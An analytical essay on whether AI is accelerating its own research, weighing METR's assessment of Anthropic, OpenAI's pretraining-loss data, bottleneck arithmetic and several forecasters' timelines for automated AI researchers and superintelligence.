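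A bottleneck also affects whether research that speeds itself up keeps accelerating. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas are found first, and each doubling makes research 1.6 times faster. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes under two months. Now suppose people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, so research can never go more than 10 times faster. The early doublings are exactly as quick as before, and the sixth takes four and a half months. After that, each doubling still takes more research, but the research gets no faster, so the tenth takes nearly 13 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why fast progress early in a takeoff is weak evidence about whether a bottleneck will appear later.

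### Whether weakness at empathy is a brake

Some people think uneven ability slows takeoff, because progress is limited by the task machines do worst. Others think takeoff requires only skill at AI research, as in Good's argument about machines that design machines, so weakness at other tasks, such as handling a frightened patient, wouldn't delay it.

These conclusions use the same arithmetic on different lists of tasks. The share f counts the work that goes into AI research, which includes noticing that an experiment has gone wrong but not comforting patients. Leading models were weak at noticing such failures in Epoch AI's real-work test. So only uneven ability across research tasks could slow down research. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff because models do poorly on theory-of-mind tests needs to say which research task would suffer.

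Empathy matters again under Davidson's definition of takeoff, because the last few per cent of the economy's tasks surely include some that require it. The same system's takeoff could then be fast when measured by the speed of its research but slow when measured by the share of jobs it can do, unless it uses its research ability to acquire the abilities it lacks.

### Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks

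METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

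The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

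Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Unreleased internal models rule that out.

A steeper trend doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Epoch AI had already found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change in how people trained models produced an acceleration of about the same size. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

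METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Much depends on that guess, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. We would expect AI to improve fastest on those tasks anyway.

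Some evidence suggests that the speed-up depends on where developers aim their training. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on this kind of setting. If a general ability were driving all the progress, we might have expected progress on WeirdML to speed up too.

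### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to what must be happening to Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up much. For overall progress to double, improvement in algorithms has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally, then

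$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto L^{1/2}\, C^{1/2}$$

With C unchanged, speeding up progress two to three times takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the uplift needed today at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Cotra's tenfold uplift means each researcher doing everything ten times faster, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people. If freed colleagues don't help with the remaining work, the bottleneck formula implies that AI must be doing at least 90% of the researchers' former work, however fast it is. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's results. Perhaps Anthropic's internal models are much better at research than the public ones Epoch AI tested, or its researchers supply the judgement and AI does nearly all the rest. The true acceleration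 may also be nearer the bottom of METR's range. At 1.3, the same square-root rule would require a far smaller uplift.

### OpenAI's pre-training loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Developers should therefore track how well it predicts. If a model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over N pieces is

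$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

and lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released this number for 13 of the company's base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

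This would matter more for the broad-competence claim than another rise in mathematics scores. Better prediction has tended to improve many skills together, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills it rewards. A takeoff driven by pre-training would probably be less uneven than one driven by practice problems. But OpenAI measured prediction on its own code, which is close to what its models already do best, so the figures don't show that prediction of speeches or medical notes improved as much.

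Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In recent data, by contrast, loss has broken from its trend but two broad capability indices have not. To explain this gap, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

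In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation for the drop in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human progress that arrived late and all at once would produce a kink like this one. That seems at least as likely as a feedback loop. If the cause is a backlog, the gains should run out over the next year, whereas a feedback loop should sustain them.

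### Surges and broad rises

How suddenly the remaining skills will arrive is a separate matter from how fast research is going. METR's time-horizon curve implies a surge. By that formula, a model's success rate on a given task goes from 10% to 90% after

$$\frac{2\ln 9}{\beta} \approx \frac{4.4}{\beta}$$

doublings of the time horizon. With β = 1 and a doubling every seven months, that takes about two and a half years, and with a doubling every four months about a year and a half. If β were only 0.25, the same change would take six years even at the faster rate.

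MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) explains why the difference matters outside AI research. Under the surge view, workers could be blindsided within a few years, even though AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. MIT FutureTech presents its study as overturning the prior view and pointing towards a broader, more gradual rise.

A gradual rise would give people more warning, and it is consistent with a wide gap in Davidson's model. But progress could be gradual across the whole economy and still be sudden in particular jobs. If a hundred tasks each went from failure to success in 18 months, but at dates scattered over ten years, their average would rise steadily for a decade, while each group of workers would have 18 months' warning. AI research is a small group of tasks, so an economy-wide average is weak evidence about whether its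 automation will be gradual.

### Current forecasts

METR's report moved several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Eli Lifland's earlier median for full coding automation, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

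Their forecasts had moved a good deal before that. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then found measurable progress running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. They deserve credit for publishing these changes, but shifts of years within a single year show that the forecast dates are imprecise.

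The fastest result in the November update depends on an assumption about breadth. Lifland and colleagues ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, but that level of taste is inferred from the speed of progress, not measured. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line, without the rest of the model, gives July or September 2027. The full model's forecast is also later when the histories are required to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

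*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Mathematics can be checked automatically, which may weaken it as evidence about other fields, but part of AI research can be too, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. The main difference is that checking a training method can take thousands of chips, far more compute than checking a proof.

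The AI researcher Ege Erdil has been more sceptical, saying on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that full automation was decades away. He has long argued that computing power and data limit progress along with research effort, so adding many automated researchers without adding chips would speed up progress much less than proportionally. In Cotra's formula, that amounts to giving computing power, C, an exponent larger than one half. With an exponent of 0.8 on computing power and 0.2 on labour, ten times the labour would raise the rate of algorithmic progress by only 58%.

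| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's eight-parameter model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
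| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

These forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different milestones. Erdil was talking about the automation of everything, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive long before that. But they also disagree about speed, since Lifland and colleagues think AI could go from automating research to beating experts at virtually everything within months.

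### What should move a forecast

Benchmark averages are a poor guide to any of these dates, and they can mislead in either direction. Suppose research has five steps that used to take equally long:

| System | Speed-up on four steps | Speed-up on the fifth | Average speed-up | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 5 |
| B, a year later | 1,000 | 10 | 802 | 48 |

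B's average is 160 times A's, yet both make research five times faster. A year later, B's average has hardly changed, but research with B is nearly ten times faster than it was a year earlier. A forecaster who tracked only the average would have greatly overestimated B's effect on research at first, then missed the later speedup.

Average benchmark scores can both overstate and understate the abilities that matter for AI research. They tend to count tasks with clear answers, which aren't always useful answers. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. But an average can also include weaknesses that have nothing to do with AI research, and it stops rising as models reach the maximum score on its older tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities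 are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The most informative observation would be an AI that completes whole research projects, from choosing the question to noticing that a result is wrong, well enough that the company stops checking its work. Without that, performance on the weakest step of research deserves more attention than the average across steps. Progress on tests that developers haven't trained for would be evidence of breadth. So would a continued fall in the loss of OpenAI's models after the two years of delayed work have run out, especially on text other than code. If progress kept accelerating while the supply of chips for experiments stayed flat, Erdil's view would become harder to hold.

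Hiring is another useful sign, since the AI Futures Project defines its milestones by which staff a company would rather do without. A laboratory that still pays very large salaries for people who can choose good experiments probably hasn't automated that work. Another famous proof by AI should change a forecast much less than one did in early 2026, because we already know AI can find such proofs.
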